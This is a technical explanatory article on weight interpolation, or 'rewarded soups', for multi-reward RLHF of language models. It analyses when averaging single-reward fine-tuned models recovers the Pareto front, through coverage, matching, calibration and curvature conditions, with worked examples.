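# When Interpolating Fine-Tuned Weights Recovers the Pareto Front of Several Rewards

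## What it means for interpolated weights to recover a Pareto front

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of adjusting a language model so that it gives the kind of answers people prefer. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the verdicts to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. They then train the language model itself to produce responses that score highly. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible response. Reward models contain errors, and a policy trained on the learned score alone may exploit them. For that reason, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF typically includes a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),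 the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average gap between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to text the policy has generated. The number $\beta$ sets how much a given departure costs.

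A single reward often fails to capture what people want. Completeness in a summary can conflict with strict faithfulness to the source, an assistant's helpfulness can conflict with its harmlessness, and users disagree about how much each should count. A developer could train a separate model for every compromise, but that would be very expensive. Weight interpolation is a proposed shortcut that fine-tunes one model per reward, then averages the models' weights in whatever proportions a user likes. It is worth using only if the averaged models are about as good as models trained separately for each compromise. Terms from multi-objective optimization make this comparison precise.

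### Dominance, the Pareto set and the Pareto front

A model with weights $\theta$ has an average score of $R_i(\theta)$ on reward $i$. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it. The table gives invented scores for four models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Pareto-optimal? | Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
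|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | yes | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | yes | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | yes | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | no (B dominates it) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The Pareto set consists of the models A, B and C, and the Pareto front consists of their scores, (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). The set is therefore in the space of weights or policies, while the front is in the space of rewards. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) makes the same distinction. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms for the set of policies, and the paper that introduced rewarded soups applies "Pareto front" to weights.

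Two different models can have identical scores, in which case only one of them is needed. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) therefore defines a Pareto coverage set as a set of policies whose values correspond to the front, where one policy per point is enough.

### What weighted training can and cannot reach

The standard way to get a model for a particular compromise is to choose non-negative preference weights $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ that sum to 1 and train a model to maximize $\sum_i \mu_i R_i(\theta)$. This is weighted training, also called linear scalarization or MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning).

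If every $\mu_i$ is positive, a maximizer of the weighted sum must be Pareto-optimal, since any model that dominated it would have a larger sum. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that this can fail when a weight is zero. A model trained with no weight on harmlessness may be less harmless than it could be without lowering the other rewards, because improving harmlessness would not change the sum.

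The converse, that every Pareto-optimal model maximizes some weighted sum, depends on the shape of the front. Plot each model as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical. Models with the same weighted sum lie on a line of slope $-\mu_1/\mu_2$, and weighted training in effect slides this line outward until it is about to leave the attainable region. Suppose the region on and below the front is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The front then bulges outward, and at each point on the front, some line touches the region there and keeps all of it on one side. The slope of that line gives the $\mu$ for which the point is optimal. Such a front is called convex, and a sweep over $\mu$ can find all of it.

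Model B, however, lies below the segment from A to C, so no preference weights select it, even though no model in the table dominates it. With weight $\mu_1$ on helpfulness, A's weighted sum is $2+7\mu_1$ and C's is $9-7\mu_1$. The larger of these is always at least 5.5, while B's sum is always 5. The selected model changes directly from C at $\mu_1=0.49$ to A at $\mu_1=0.51$.

Several results give conditions under which such dents cannot occur. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) recounts that if the losses are convex functions of the model's weights, sweeping the task weights should be enough to explore the whole front. Randomizing between policies also removes dents. For example, a coin flip between A and C has expected scores (5.5, 5.5), which dominate B. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove the general result that if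 an agent may pick among policies at random at the outset, the attainable values form a convex polytope, and each Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum. Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The problem is not convex in the policy, but it becomes strongly convex when one describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Even then, evenly spaced values of $\mu$ usually give unevenly spaced points on the front.

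These last two results concern all policies, or all random mixtures of them. A network of fixed size cannot in general reproduce a random choice between two settings of its weights, so its front may still have dents. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that this happens even in a two-layer linear network when its shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks. The attainable scores then form several intersecting surfaces. In their three-task example, a Pareto-optimal point with balanced performance lies in the valley where three surfaces meet, and no choice of task weights reaches it. When the shared layer is wide enough, every task attains its best loss at once and the front shrinks to a single point. Widening the network helps little in RLHF, because the rewards judge the same response and can conflict however large the network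 is.

### The rewarded-soup procedure

Weighted training needs a separate run for each $\mu$. A grid over preferences in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-phase procedure that needs only one run per reward.

1. Training. Start from one shared set of weights, already pre-trained and, for a language model, already tuned to follow instructions. Run $N$ separate fine-tunings from it, one for each reward, changing nothing else. The results are the single-reward models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$.
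2. Selection. Average the weights number by number, $\theta(\lambda)=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$, with interpolation coefficients $\lambda_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. Try a sample of coefficient vectors, score each averaged model on validation data with the user's own reward, and keep the best.
3. Inference. Run the chosen average as an ordinary single network.

The rewarded soup is the set of all the models $\theta(\lambda)$. In one experiment, both fine-tunings started from LLaMA-7b, a language model tuned to follow instructions, and two reward models scored its news summaries for completeness and factuality. After that, each further compromise between the two rewards required only averaging the fine-tuned weights and running some test prompts.

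Averaging two networks' weights is different from averaging their behaviour, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights. The average of two good networks can therefore be a bad one, so if interpolation works, some further fact must explain why.

### Coverage, matching and calibration

Claims that interpolation "recovers the Pareto front" can mean at least three things.

Coverage is the claim that the rewarded soup is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that every interpolated model is Pareto-optimal and every point on the front corresponds to an interpolated model.

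Matching is the claim that for every $\mu$ there is some $\lambda$ with

$$\sum_i \mu_i R_i\big(\theta(\lambda)\big)=\max_{\theta}\sum_i \mu_i R_i(\theta).$$

A user with any linear preference can then find a best model somewhere in the soup, though perhaps only by searching.

Calibration is the claim that $\lambda=\mu$ is always such a choice. If it holds, a user who cares 70% about helpfulness and 30% about harmlessness can average the weights 70:30 without searching for a better ratio.

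Calibration implies matching and comes close to implying coverage. Every coefficient vector $\lambda$ is also a possible preference $\mu$, so under calibration each interpolated model is optimal for some preference, and nothing dominates it if its coefficients are all positive. If the front is also convex and each $\mu$ selects a single point on it, the interpolated models reach every point of the front. Matching alone is weaker because it allows some interpolated models to be dominated, as long as each $\mu$ has an optimal model among the others. It also doesn't determine whether any interpolated model reaches a point in a dent, such as B, because no linear preference selects that point.

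The original procedure needs only matching, because its selection phase searches for $\lambda$. Later descriptions often assume calibration too. Lee and colleagues define rewarded soup as averaging in the proportions given by the preference vector, and *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes soup-like methods as setting $\lambda=\mu$. A poor result for the 50:50 average at equal preferences counts against calibration. Whether it also counts against matching depends on how well the other averages perform.

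### The two working hypotheses and Lemma 1

Ramé and colleagues rest their method on two "working hypotheses". The first is linear mode connectivity. For all coefficients $\lambda$ and every reward $k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The term comes from work on a single loss. In the usual definition, which *BUMP* (2026) restates, the loss barrier between two networks with about the same loss is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the average loss at the two ends. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is near zero. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers commonly observe this when the networks share an early stretch of training, or after permuting the neurons of one network to line up with the other's. The networks in a rewarded soup share that stretch by construction.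 Ramé and colleagues require the inequality to hold for each of several rewards, on which the endpoints may score very differently. If the single-reward models are A and C from the table, the halfway model must score at least 5.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

That is a fairly weak condition. Picking model $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ for each answer would give exactly $\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$ in expectation. Linear mode connectivity therefore only requires the interpolated model to be no worse than random switching between the original models, and it doesn't imply coverage, matching or calibration. For example, if weighted training could reach (7, 7), a halfway model at (5.5, 5.5) would satisfy the inequality but still be far from optimal.

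The second hypothesis is coverage itself, meaning that the set $\{\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\}$, over all coefficients $\lambda$, is a Pareto coverage set of the rewards. Matching then follows from the paper's Lemma 1. If this hypothesis holds, and the user's reward is $\hat R=\sum_i\hat\mu_i R_i$ with non-negative $\hat\mu_i$ summing to 1, then some $\lambda$ makes $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ optimal for $\hat R$.

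To prove this, let $\theta$ maximize $\hat R$. If some $\theta'$ dominated $\theta$, it would have a larger weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of $\theta$. So $\theta$ is Pareto-optimal, and by coverage some interpolated model has the same score as $\theta$ on every reward. That model therefore also maximizes $\hat R$.

The argument as written has a small gap when some weights are zero, the case Lee and colleagues single out. A $\theta'$ that improves only a reward with zero weight ties with $\theta$ on $\hat R$ rather than beating it. We can fix this by choosing $\theta$ to have the largest unweighted total $\sum_i R_i$ among all maximizers of $\hat R$. Such a $\theta$ exists if, say, the attainable scores form a closed and bounded set. Any model that dominated it would also maximize $\hat R$ and would have a larger total, which is impossible, so the lemma still holds.

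The proof shows that a suitable $\lambda$ exists but doesn't identify it, so it doesn't establish calibration. Ramé and colleagues remark that in practice one can set $\lambda=\hat\mu$ or choose $\lambda$ on held-out samples, and they support this with an image-captioning experiment. The lemma also doesn't cover users whose preferences are not a weighted sum of the rewards.

### Optimal relative to what

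Whether a model is Pareto-optimal depends on which other models are available. If we removed B from the table, D would join the Pareto set without changing. For a real network, nobody knows the best scores that any setting of its weights could achieve, and a better starting point, better data or a better training algorithm could push the whole front outward.

Ramé and colleagues accept this and define the front relative to the weights that fine-tuning can reach under a shared procedure. They fix the initialization, algorithm and hyperparameters, including the KL coefficient, which is 0.05 in their summarization runs and 0.2 in their other language tasks. Their reference is weighted training, so in practice "optimal" means as good as weighted training under the same procedure.

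This standard is sensible but has two oddities. Weighted training is an imperfect optimizer, so a soup can score above it, as happened in a few of their experiments. This shows that the reference runs fell short of the true front, but not that the soup reached it. Also, where the front curves inward, weighted training gives no reference point, even if an interpolated model lands there.

### Curvature and the quadratic approximation

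The theorems that justify interpolation most directly replace each reward by a simpler function near its peak. With a single weight, the idea is the familiar one from calculus. At a maximum $\theta^*$ the slope is zero, so the leading term in how the reward falls away is the second derivative:

$$R(\theta)\approx R(\theta^*)+\tfrac12R''(\theta^*)(\theta-\theta^*)^2.$$

For example, $R(\theta)=\cos\theta$ peaks at 0 with value 1 and second derivative $-1$, so its quadratic approximation there is $1-\theta^2/2$. At $\theta=0.2$ the approximation gives 0.980, correct to three decimals. At $\theta=2$ it gives $-1$, while the true value is about $-0.42$. The approximation is useful only if fine-tuning stays close to the peaks.

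With many weights, the Hessian matrix replaces the second derivative. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the second derivative of the reward with respect to weights $j$ and $k$. The Hessian describes how sharply the reward falls in each direction away from the peak, which ranges from steeply to hardly at all.

A model with one weight shows that coverage and matching can hold when calibration fails. Let $R_1(\theta)=-\theta^2$ and $R_2(\theta)=-4(\theta-1)^2$. The rewards peak at 0 and 1, and their second derivatives are $-2$ and $-8$, so the second is four times as sharply curved. The interpolated models are the points between 0 and 1, which are exactly the Pareto set, so coverage and matching hold. Calibration fails because the best weight at equal preferences is $\theta=0.8$, with a weighted reward of $-0.40$, whereas the 50:50 average, $\theta=0.5$, gets $-0.625$. The optimum is closer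 to the second reward's peak because that reward falls faster as $\theta$ moves away from its peak.

With two weights, matching can fail as well. Xie and colleagues use the rewards

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2,$$

with peaks at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. At equal preferences the optimum is $(2,-0.6)$, where the weighted reward is $-2.6$. The 50:50 average is $(2,0)$ and gets $-3.5$. Xie and colleagues present this shortfall of 0.9 as evidence that merging single-reward models is suboptimal, but most of it is miscalibration. Moving along the line between the two peaks to $\lambda_2=5/7$ raises the weighted reward to about $-2.86$. The remaining 0.26 is out of reach for any average of the two models. In the $x$ direction the rewards are equally curved and the optimum lies halfway between the peaks. In the $y$ direction the second reward is four times as sharp, and the optimum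 lies 80% of the way towards its peak. A single coefficient has to serve both directions, and 5/7, about 71%, is the best it can do.

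## Exact recovery when rewards share the same curvature

Interpolation failed in the two-weight example because the two directions had different best compromises, and a single coefficient could not match both. If the rewards' curvatures differ by the same factor in every direction, the best compromise lies the same fraction of the way between the rewards' optima in each direction, so one coefficient is enough. The rewarded soups paper proves this, as does the literature on test problems for optimization algorithms, where designers of the problems need to know the Pareto set exactly.

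### The best model as a weighted average

In an appendix, Ramé and colleagues start with rewards that fall away from their peaks equally fast in every direction:

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2 .$$

Reward $i$ peaks at $\theta_i$, the double bars denote ordinary distance, and the positive number $\eta_i$, which may differ between rewards, sets how steep the reward is. These functions are concave, so they have no lower peaks where training could get stuck, and the paper therefore assumes that each single-reward model reaches its $\theta_i$.

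For preference weights $\mu$, the gradient of the weighted reward is $-2\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i(\theta-\theta_i)$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_j\mu_j\eta_j}.$$

This is the paper's Lemma 2. The fractions multiplying the $\theta_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so $\hat\theta$ is an interpolated model, with coefficients

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\mu_i\eta_i}{\sum_j\mu_j\eta_j}.$$

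The weighted reward is strictly concave, so $\hat\theta$ is its only maximizer. Completing the square shows that choosing another model $\theta$ lowers the weighted reward by $\big(\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i\big)\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$.

The lemma establishes matching. Coverage holds too, and a geometric argument shows why. Start from an interpolated model $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ and move it by any non-zero vector $v$. The terms linear in $v$ cancel, which leaves

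$$\sum_i\lambda_i\|\theta+v-\theta_i\|^2=\sum_i\lambda_i\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2+\|v\|^2 .$$

The average squared distance to the peaks has grown, so the model is now farther from at least one peak, and that reward has fallen. Moving away from an interpolated model therefore cannot improve one reward without lowering another. The convex hull of the peaks is the set of all their weighted averages (a segment for two peaks, a filled triangle for three that are not in line). For any model outside the hull, the nearest point in the hull is closer to every peak and so scores higher on every reward. The Pareto set is therefore exactly the convex hull. This argument requires only that each reward falls as the distance to its peak grows.

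### Peaks of any shared shape

A real reward is much more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others. A general quadratic reward allows for this:

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-(\theta-\theta_i)^\top A_i(\theta-\theta_i),$$

where $A_i$ is a symmetric matrix and the Hessian is $-2A_i$. Suppose every $A_i$ is positive definite, meaning that the reward falls in every direction away from its peak. Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, prove that for any number of such functions the Pareto set consists of the points

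$$\hat\theta(\mu)=\Big(\sum_i\mu_iA_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i\mu_iA_i\theta_i .$$

This is an average whose weights are matrices instead of numbers, and in general it can lie outside the convex hull of the peaks. But if the Hessians are proportional, with $A_i=\eta_iA$ for a common matrix $A$, then $A$ cancels. The formula for $\hat\theta$ becomes the one in Lemma 2, and the Pareto set is again the convex hull of the peaks. Toure, Auger and colleagues had already proved this for two functions in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018).

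The eigenvalues of the common matrix $A$ can be arbitrarily unequal. A reward may fall a million times faster in one direction than in another, provided the other rewards do the same. This works because the linear change of coordinates $\theta\mapsto A^{1/2}\theta$ makes every reward fall equally fast in all directions from its peak, and it preserves averages.

Proportional Hessians are a stronger requirement than equal steepness. Toure and colleagues took two matrices with the same eigenvalues, 1 and 10, and rotated each at random. The resulting functions were each ten times as steep in one direction as in another, but their steep directions differed, and the Pareto sets were curved.

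Neural networks also have directions in which the reward does not change, so $A$ is only positive semidefinite. The gradient of the weighted reward is $-2A\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i(\theta-\theta_i)$, which is still zero at the same average. The peaks are no longer unique, and the Pareto set includes models outside the hull, but these have the same scores as models inside it, so the soup is still a Pareto coverage set.

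A limit on how far training may move the weights is more harmful. Let two round rewards with $\eta=1$ peak at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and suppose training must stay within distance 1 of its starting point at the origin. The best allowed single-reward models are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average, $(0.5,0.5)$, scores $-2.5$ on both rewards, while the allowed model $(0.71,0.71)$ scores about $-2.17$ on both. Auger and colleagues show that the Pareto set under a convex constraint is a projection of the unconstrained set onto the allowed region, and here that projection is an arc. Freezing some of the weights avoids this problem, because proportional curvatures stay proportional on the remaining weights. Unlike a hard limit, a KL penalty becomes part of each reward, and it may even be a source of shared curvature.

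### Why the coefficients differ from the preferences

Lemma 2 gives $\lambda=\mu$ for every preference only when all the $\eta_i$ are equal. With $\eta_1=1$, $\eta_2=4$ and equal preferences, the products $\mu_i\eta_i$ are 0.5 and 2, and dividing by their sum gives $\lambda_1=0.2$ and $\lambda_2=0.8$. This is the earlier one-weight example, with peaks at 0 and 1. The table shows this example across the range of preferences.

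| $\mu_2$ | Best $\lambda_2$ | $R_1$ at best $\lambda$ | $R_2$ at best $\lambda$ | Weighted reward at best $\lambda$ | Weighted reward at $\lambda=\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.33 | −0.73 | −0.43 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | −0.85 | −0.02 | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model in the second column belongs to the soup, so coverage is perfect. A user who sets $\lambda=\mu$ also gets a Pareto-optimal model, but it is optimal for preferences other than their own. For example, the 50:50 average is the best model for a user with $\mu_2=0.2$.

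Nobody measures $\eta_i$ directly in a language model, but for two rewards the ratio is easy to find. Let $\Delta_1=R_1(\theta_1)-R_1(\theta_2)$ be what the first reward loses when one swaps its own model for the other one, and define $\Delta_2=R_2(\theta_2)-R_2(\theta_1)$ likewise. With proportional Hessians, $\Delta_2/\Delta_1=\eta_2/\eta_1$, so

$$\lambda_2=\frac{\mu_2\Delta_2}{\mu_1\Delta_1+\mu_2\Delta_2}.$$

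Ramé and colleagues derive this expression as a step in another proof. Computing it requires the scores of two models on each of two rewards. In the table's example, $\Delta_1=1$ and $\Delta_2=4$.

The formula also shows that calibration depends on the units of the rewards. If a developer doubles every score from one reward model, that reward's $\eta$ doubles and the best $\lambda$ for a given $\mu$ changes, but the Pareto set stays the same. Dividing each reward by its $\Delta_i$ makes $\lambda=\mu$ correct for preferences stated in the new units. Since the scale of a learned reward is largely arbitrary, a badly calibrated soup may need only this rescaling.

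*Bone Soups* (2025) treats $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as separate quantities. It trains models on mixtures of the rewards. For a preference $\mu$, it writes $\mu$ as a combination of the mixtures and merges the models using its coefficients. The method still ignores curvature, but the theory above suggests that it should reduce the error. In the table's example, models trained on 70:30 and 30:70 mixtures would have optima at about 0.63 and 0.90. For equal preferences, the method averages the two models equally and gets 0.77, close to the optimum of 0.8. The loss in weighted reward is about 0.003 instead of 0.225.

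Some evaluations would not detect the miscalibration. The controllability score of Xie and colleagues checks whether the rewards are in the same order as the preferences, so that users who put more weight on a reward get more of it. In the table's example, setting $\lambda=\mu$ gets a perfect score because $R_2$ rises and $R_1$ falls steadily as $\lambda_2$ grows, even though every user with intermediate preferences gets the wrong model.

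### Spacing along the front

Calibration is also different from even spacing. In the table, the first quarter-step in $\mu_2$ takes $R_2$ from $-4$ to $-0.73$, while the last one changes neither reward by more than 0.15. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for this. For one weight and peaks one unit apart, the scores move along the front, per unit change in $\mu_2$, at speed

$$\frac{2\eta_1^2\eta_2^2\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}}{(\mu_1\eta_1+\mu_2\eta_2)^3}.$$

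With $\eta_1=1$ and $\eta_2=4$, the speed is 32 at one end and 0.5 at the other, a ratio of 64, which is the cube of the curvature ratio. Even with equal curvatures, the speed at the ends is about 1.4 times the speed in the middle.

Their method, SURF, spreads the models out by adjusting the preferences. It trains models at evenly spaced preferences $\mu$, measures the gaps between neighbouring scores, shifts the preferences to even out those gaps, and repeats. When they trained a small language model to summarize Reddit posts, the largest gap was on average 2.9 times the smallest, compared with 5.9 times for evenly spaced preferences with the same amount of training. If a soup covers the front, getting an even spread takes much less compute, because a developer can score many averages and keep the well-spaced ones without further training.

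### A weaker condition for two rewards

For two rewards, the Hessians need not be proportional in every direction. Only one direction matters, the difference $\delta=\theta_2-\theta_1$ between the two models. In *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems*, Glasmachers (2018) shows that the Pareto set is the segment between the peaks if

$$A_2\delta=c\,A_1\delta$$

for some positive number $c$. A vector with this property is called a generalized eigenvector of the two matrices.

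To see why it works, consider the point $\theta_1+t\delta$ on the segment. There the gradient of the weighted reward is zero when

$$\mu_1t\,A_1\delta=\mu_2(1-t)\,A_2\delta .$$

Under this condition, both sides are multiples of the same vector, and $t=c\mu_2/(\mu_1+c\mu_2)$ makes them equal, so every preference has its optimum on the segment. The two rewards' gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between the peaks, so a step off the segment cannot improve both rewards.

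The condition is also necessary. Suppose the optimum for some $\mu$ with two positive entries lies on the segment, so that the last equation holds for some $t \in [0,1]$. At $t=0$ or $t=1$ exactly one side would be zero, so $0<t<1$ and $A_2\delta$ is a positive multiple of $A_1\delta$. Since one such $\mu$ is enough for this argument, the segment contains either the optimum for every preference or only the optima at the two peaks.

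The example from Xie and colleagues fails this test. The Hessians are $A_1=\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $A_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, and the peaks are $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, so $\delta=(2,-2)$, $A_1\delta=(2,-2)$, and $A_2\delta=(2,-8)$. The two products are not proportional, so no average of the two models is optimal for any intermediate preference. With the same Hessians but the second peak at $(3,1)$, $\delta$ and both products would equal $(2,0)$, and interpolation would be exact and calibrated.

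*Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) contains a case with more symmetry. The peaks are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the curvature matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&\sigma\\ \sigma&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\sigma\\-\sigma&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ both have eigenvalues $1+\sigma$ and $1-\sigma$, and the rewards have the same curvature along the segment between the models. But $A_1\delta=(-2,-2\sigma)$ and $A_2\delta=(-2,2\sigma)$ are proportional only if $\sigma=0$, and the paper likewise finds that the Pareto set bends away from the segment exactly when $\sigma>0$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the best model for equal preferences is $(0,0.5)$, half a unit off the segment. Exact recovery therefore requires more than equal curvature along the segment, because the cross terms, which describe how moving along it changes the slope in other directions, must also match.

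Exact recovery without proportional Hessians is a coincidence unless something about training favours it. Two typical matrices for a model with $d$ weights have only $d$ generalized eigenvectors, up to scaling, so a difference vector chosen at random would not be one of them. Glasmachers creates his test problems by constructing the matrices around $\delta$ or by picking $\delta$ from the eigenvectors. He notes that with more than two rewards, every pair of Hessians must be compatible.

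The soup's scores alone are not enough to determine whether the two Hessians are proportional. For any two quadratic rewards, whatever their Hessians, the model at $\theta_1+t\delta$ scores $t^2\Delta_1$ below the peak on the first reward and $(1-t)^2\Delta_2$ below the peak on the second. On each reward, the halfway model therefore scores three quarters of the way from the worse endpoint to the better one. Toure and colleagues prove that this curve is the true front when the Hessians are proportional. When they are not, the soup traces the same curve, but the true front lies further out. Detecting the difference requires a model off the segment, such as one trained on a weighted sum of the rewards.

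### Rewards that are not quadratic

The rewards so far have been exact quadratics, but the Pareto set depends only on how the models rank under each reward. Toure and colleagues observe that it stays the same if one replaces each $R_i$ with $g_i(R_i)$, where $g_i$ is any strictly increasing function, because this preserves the rankings. Auger and colleagues extend this to any number of objectives, with constraints.

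The convex-hull result therefore covers every family of the form

$$R_i(\theta)=g_i\big(-(\theta-\theta_i)^\top A(\theta-\theta_i)\big),$$

with one shared matrix $A$ and a different increasing $g_i$ for each reward. Such a reward can level off far from its peak, as $e^{-\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2}$ does, or have a sharp point at the top. It need not be concave. What the rewards have to share is the shape of their contours, the surfaces on which the score is constant.

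This extra generality is useful because measured rewards are not always quadratic between the models. In one of their image-captioning experiments, Ramé and colleagues interpolated between a model trained on BLEU1 and one trained on ROUGE, two measures of a caption's word overlap with reference captions. ROUGE varied quadratically with the interpolation coefficient, but BLEU1 varied linearly. A quadratic that peaks at the BLEU1 model cannot vary linearly between the models, but an increasing function of one can, so the linear curve does not rule out coverage. It isn't evidence for coverage either, since it only describes the line between the models.

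The function $g_i$ has to act on a model's average score, though, not on the score of each response. Suppose one model scores 4 on every response, while another scores 0 on half of them and 9 on the rest. The second model has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If we take the square root of each response's score before averaging, the first model has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squashing a reward model's outputs before training can therefore change the Pareto set, even if the squashing function is increasing.

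### A front that weighted training cannot trace

An increasing transformation leaves the Pareto set alone but can bend the front. A simple family shows how far this goes. Let

$$R_i(\theta)=-\|\theta-\theta_i\|^s$$

for two peaks one unit apart. Each reward is an increasing function of $-\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$, so the Pareto set is the segment between the peaks for every positive $s$. The front changes with $s$, as both Glasmachers and Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2026), in *BONO-Bench*, use to generate test problems with fronts of different shapes. At either endpoint one reward is 0 and the other is $-1$, so the endpoint average is always $-0.5$.

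| $s$ | Midpoint's score on each reward | Endpoint average | Front | Best model at equal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 | bulges outward | the midpoint |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | straight | any point on the segment |
| 1/2 | −0.71 | −0.5 | curves inward | either endpoint |

In the last row, each reward is minus the square root of the distance to its peak. The midpoint is Pareto-optimal, since any other model is further from at least one peak. But it scores $-0.71$ on each reward, below the endpoint average of $-0.5$, so linear mode connectivity fails. Weighted training at equal preferences would produce an endpoint, with a weighted reward of $-0.5$, while the midpoint has the lowest weighted reward on the segment.

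Changing the preference does not let weighted training reach the rest of the front. At distance $t$ from the first peak, the weighted reward is $-\mu_1\sqrt t-\mu_2\sqrt{1-t}$, which curves upward, so its maximum is at an end of the segment. Weighted training therefore returns the model for whichever reward has the greater weight, switching at $\mu=0.5$. Sweeping over every possible $\mu$ finds only two points of the front, while the soup contains all of it.

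Linear mode connectivity does not imply coverage, and square-root distances show that coverage does not imply linear mode connectivity either.

Whether the extra points are worth having depends on the user. As with model B in the earlier table, a coin flip between the two endpoint models does better on average than the midpoint. Someone who cares only about averages over many responses should prefer the coin flip, while someone who needs a single model that is never extreme may prefer the midpoint. Interpolation can recover the front without matching weighted training. No other setting of the weights dominates the midpoint, but its weighted reward is 0.21 short of what weighted training attains.

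## The loss when rewards differ in curvature

If two rewards differ in curvature, the best compromise between them is usually not an average of the two single-reward models. For quadratic rewards, it is the matrix-weighted average that Auger and colleagues derive:

$$\hat\theta(\mu)=\Big(\sum_i\mu_iA_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i\mu_iA_i\theta_i .$$

Here $A_i$ is the curvature matrix of reward $i$, which peaks at $\theta_i$. Putting the Hessians $-2A_i$ in place of the $A_i$ gives the same model, because the factor cancels. Any other model $\theta$ falls short of the best weighted reward by

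$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Big(\sum_i\mu_iA_i\Big)(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The loss from interpolating is the smallest value of this expression among the averaged models. It depends on how far the optimum is from those models and how sharply the weighted reward falls in that direction.

### A curved path between the single-reward models

With two rewards, $\hat\theta$ moves from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ as $\mu_2$ goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the formula at $\mu_2=0$ shows that $\hat\theta$ leaves $\theta_1$ in the direction $A_1^{-1}A_2\delta$, where $\delta=\theta_2-\theta_1$, while the interpolated models leave in the direction $\delta$. These directions agree only if $A_2\delta$ is a multiple of $A_1\delta$, which is the condition for exact recovery that Glasmachers found. Otherwise the path of optimal models is curved and meets the segment between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ only at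 its ends.

The two-weight example from *Bone Soups* has rewards

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2 .$$

For these, the formula gives

$$\hat\theta=\Big(1+2\mu_2,\ \frac{1-5\mu_2}{1+3\mu_2}\Big),$$

which is an arc of the hyperbola $y=(7-5x)/(3x-1)$. The arc leaves the first peak, $(1,1)$, four times as steeply as the segment and arrives at the second, $(3,-1)$, a quarter as steeply. The second reward is most sensitive to $y$, so a user who gives it even a little weight should change $y$ first.

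The path can also reach weight values that neither single-reward model comes near. In the symmetric case from *Hedging on the Frontier*, the peaks are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the curvature matrices have off-diagonal entries $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$. Writing $d=\mu_1-\mu_2$, the optimum is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\big(d(1-\sigma^2),\ \sigma(1-d^2)\big)}{1-\sigma^2d^2}.$$

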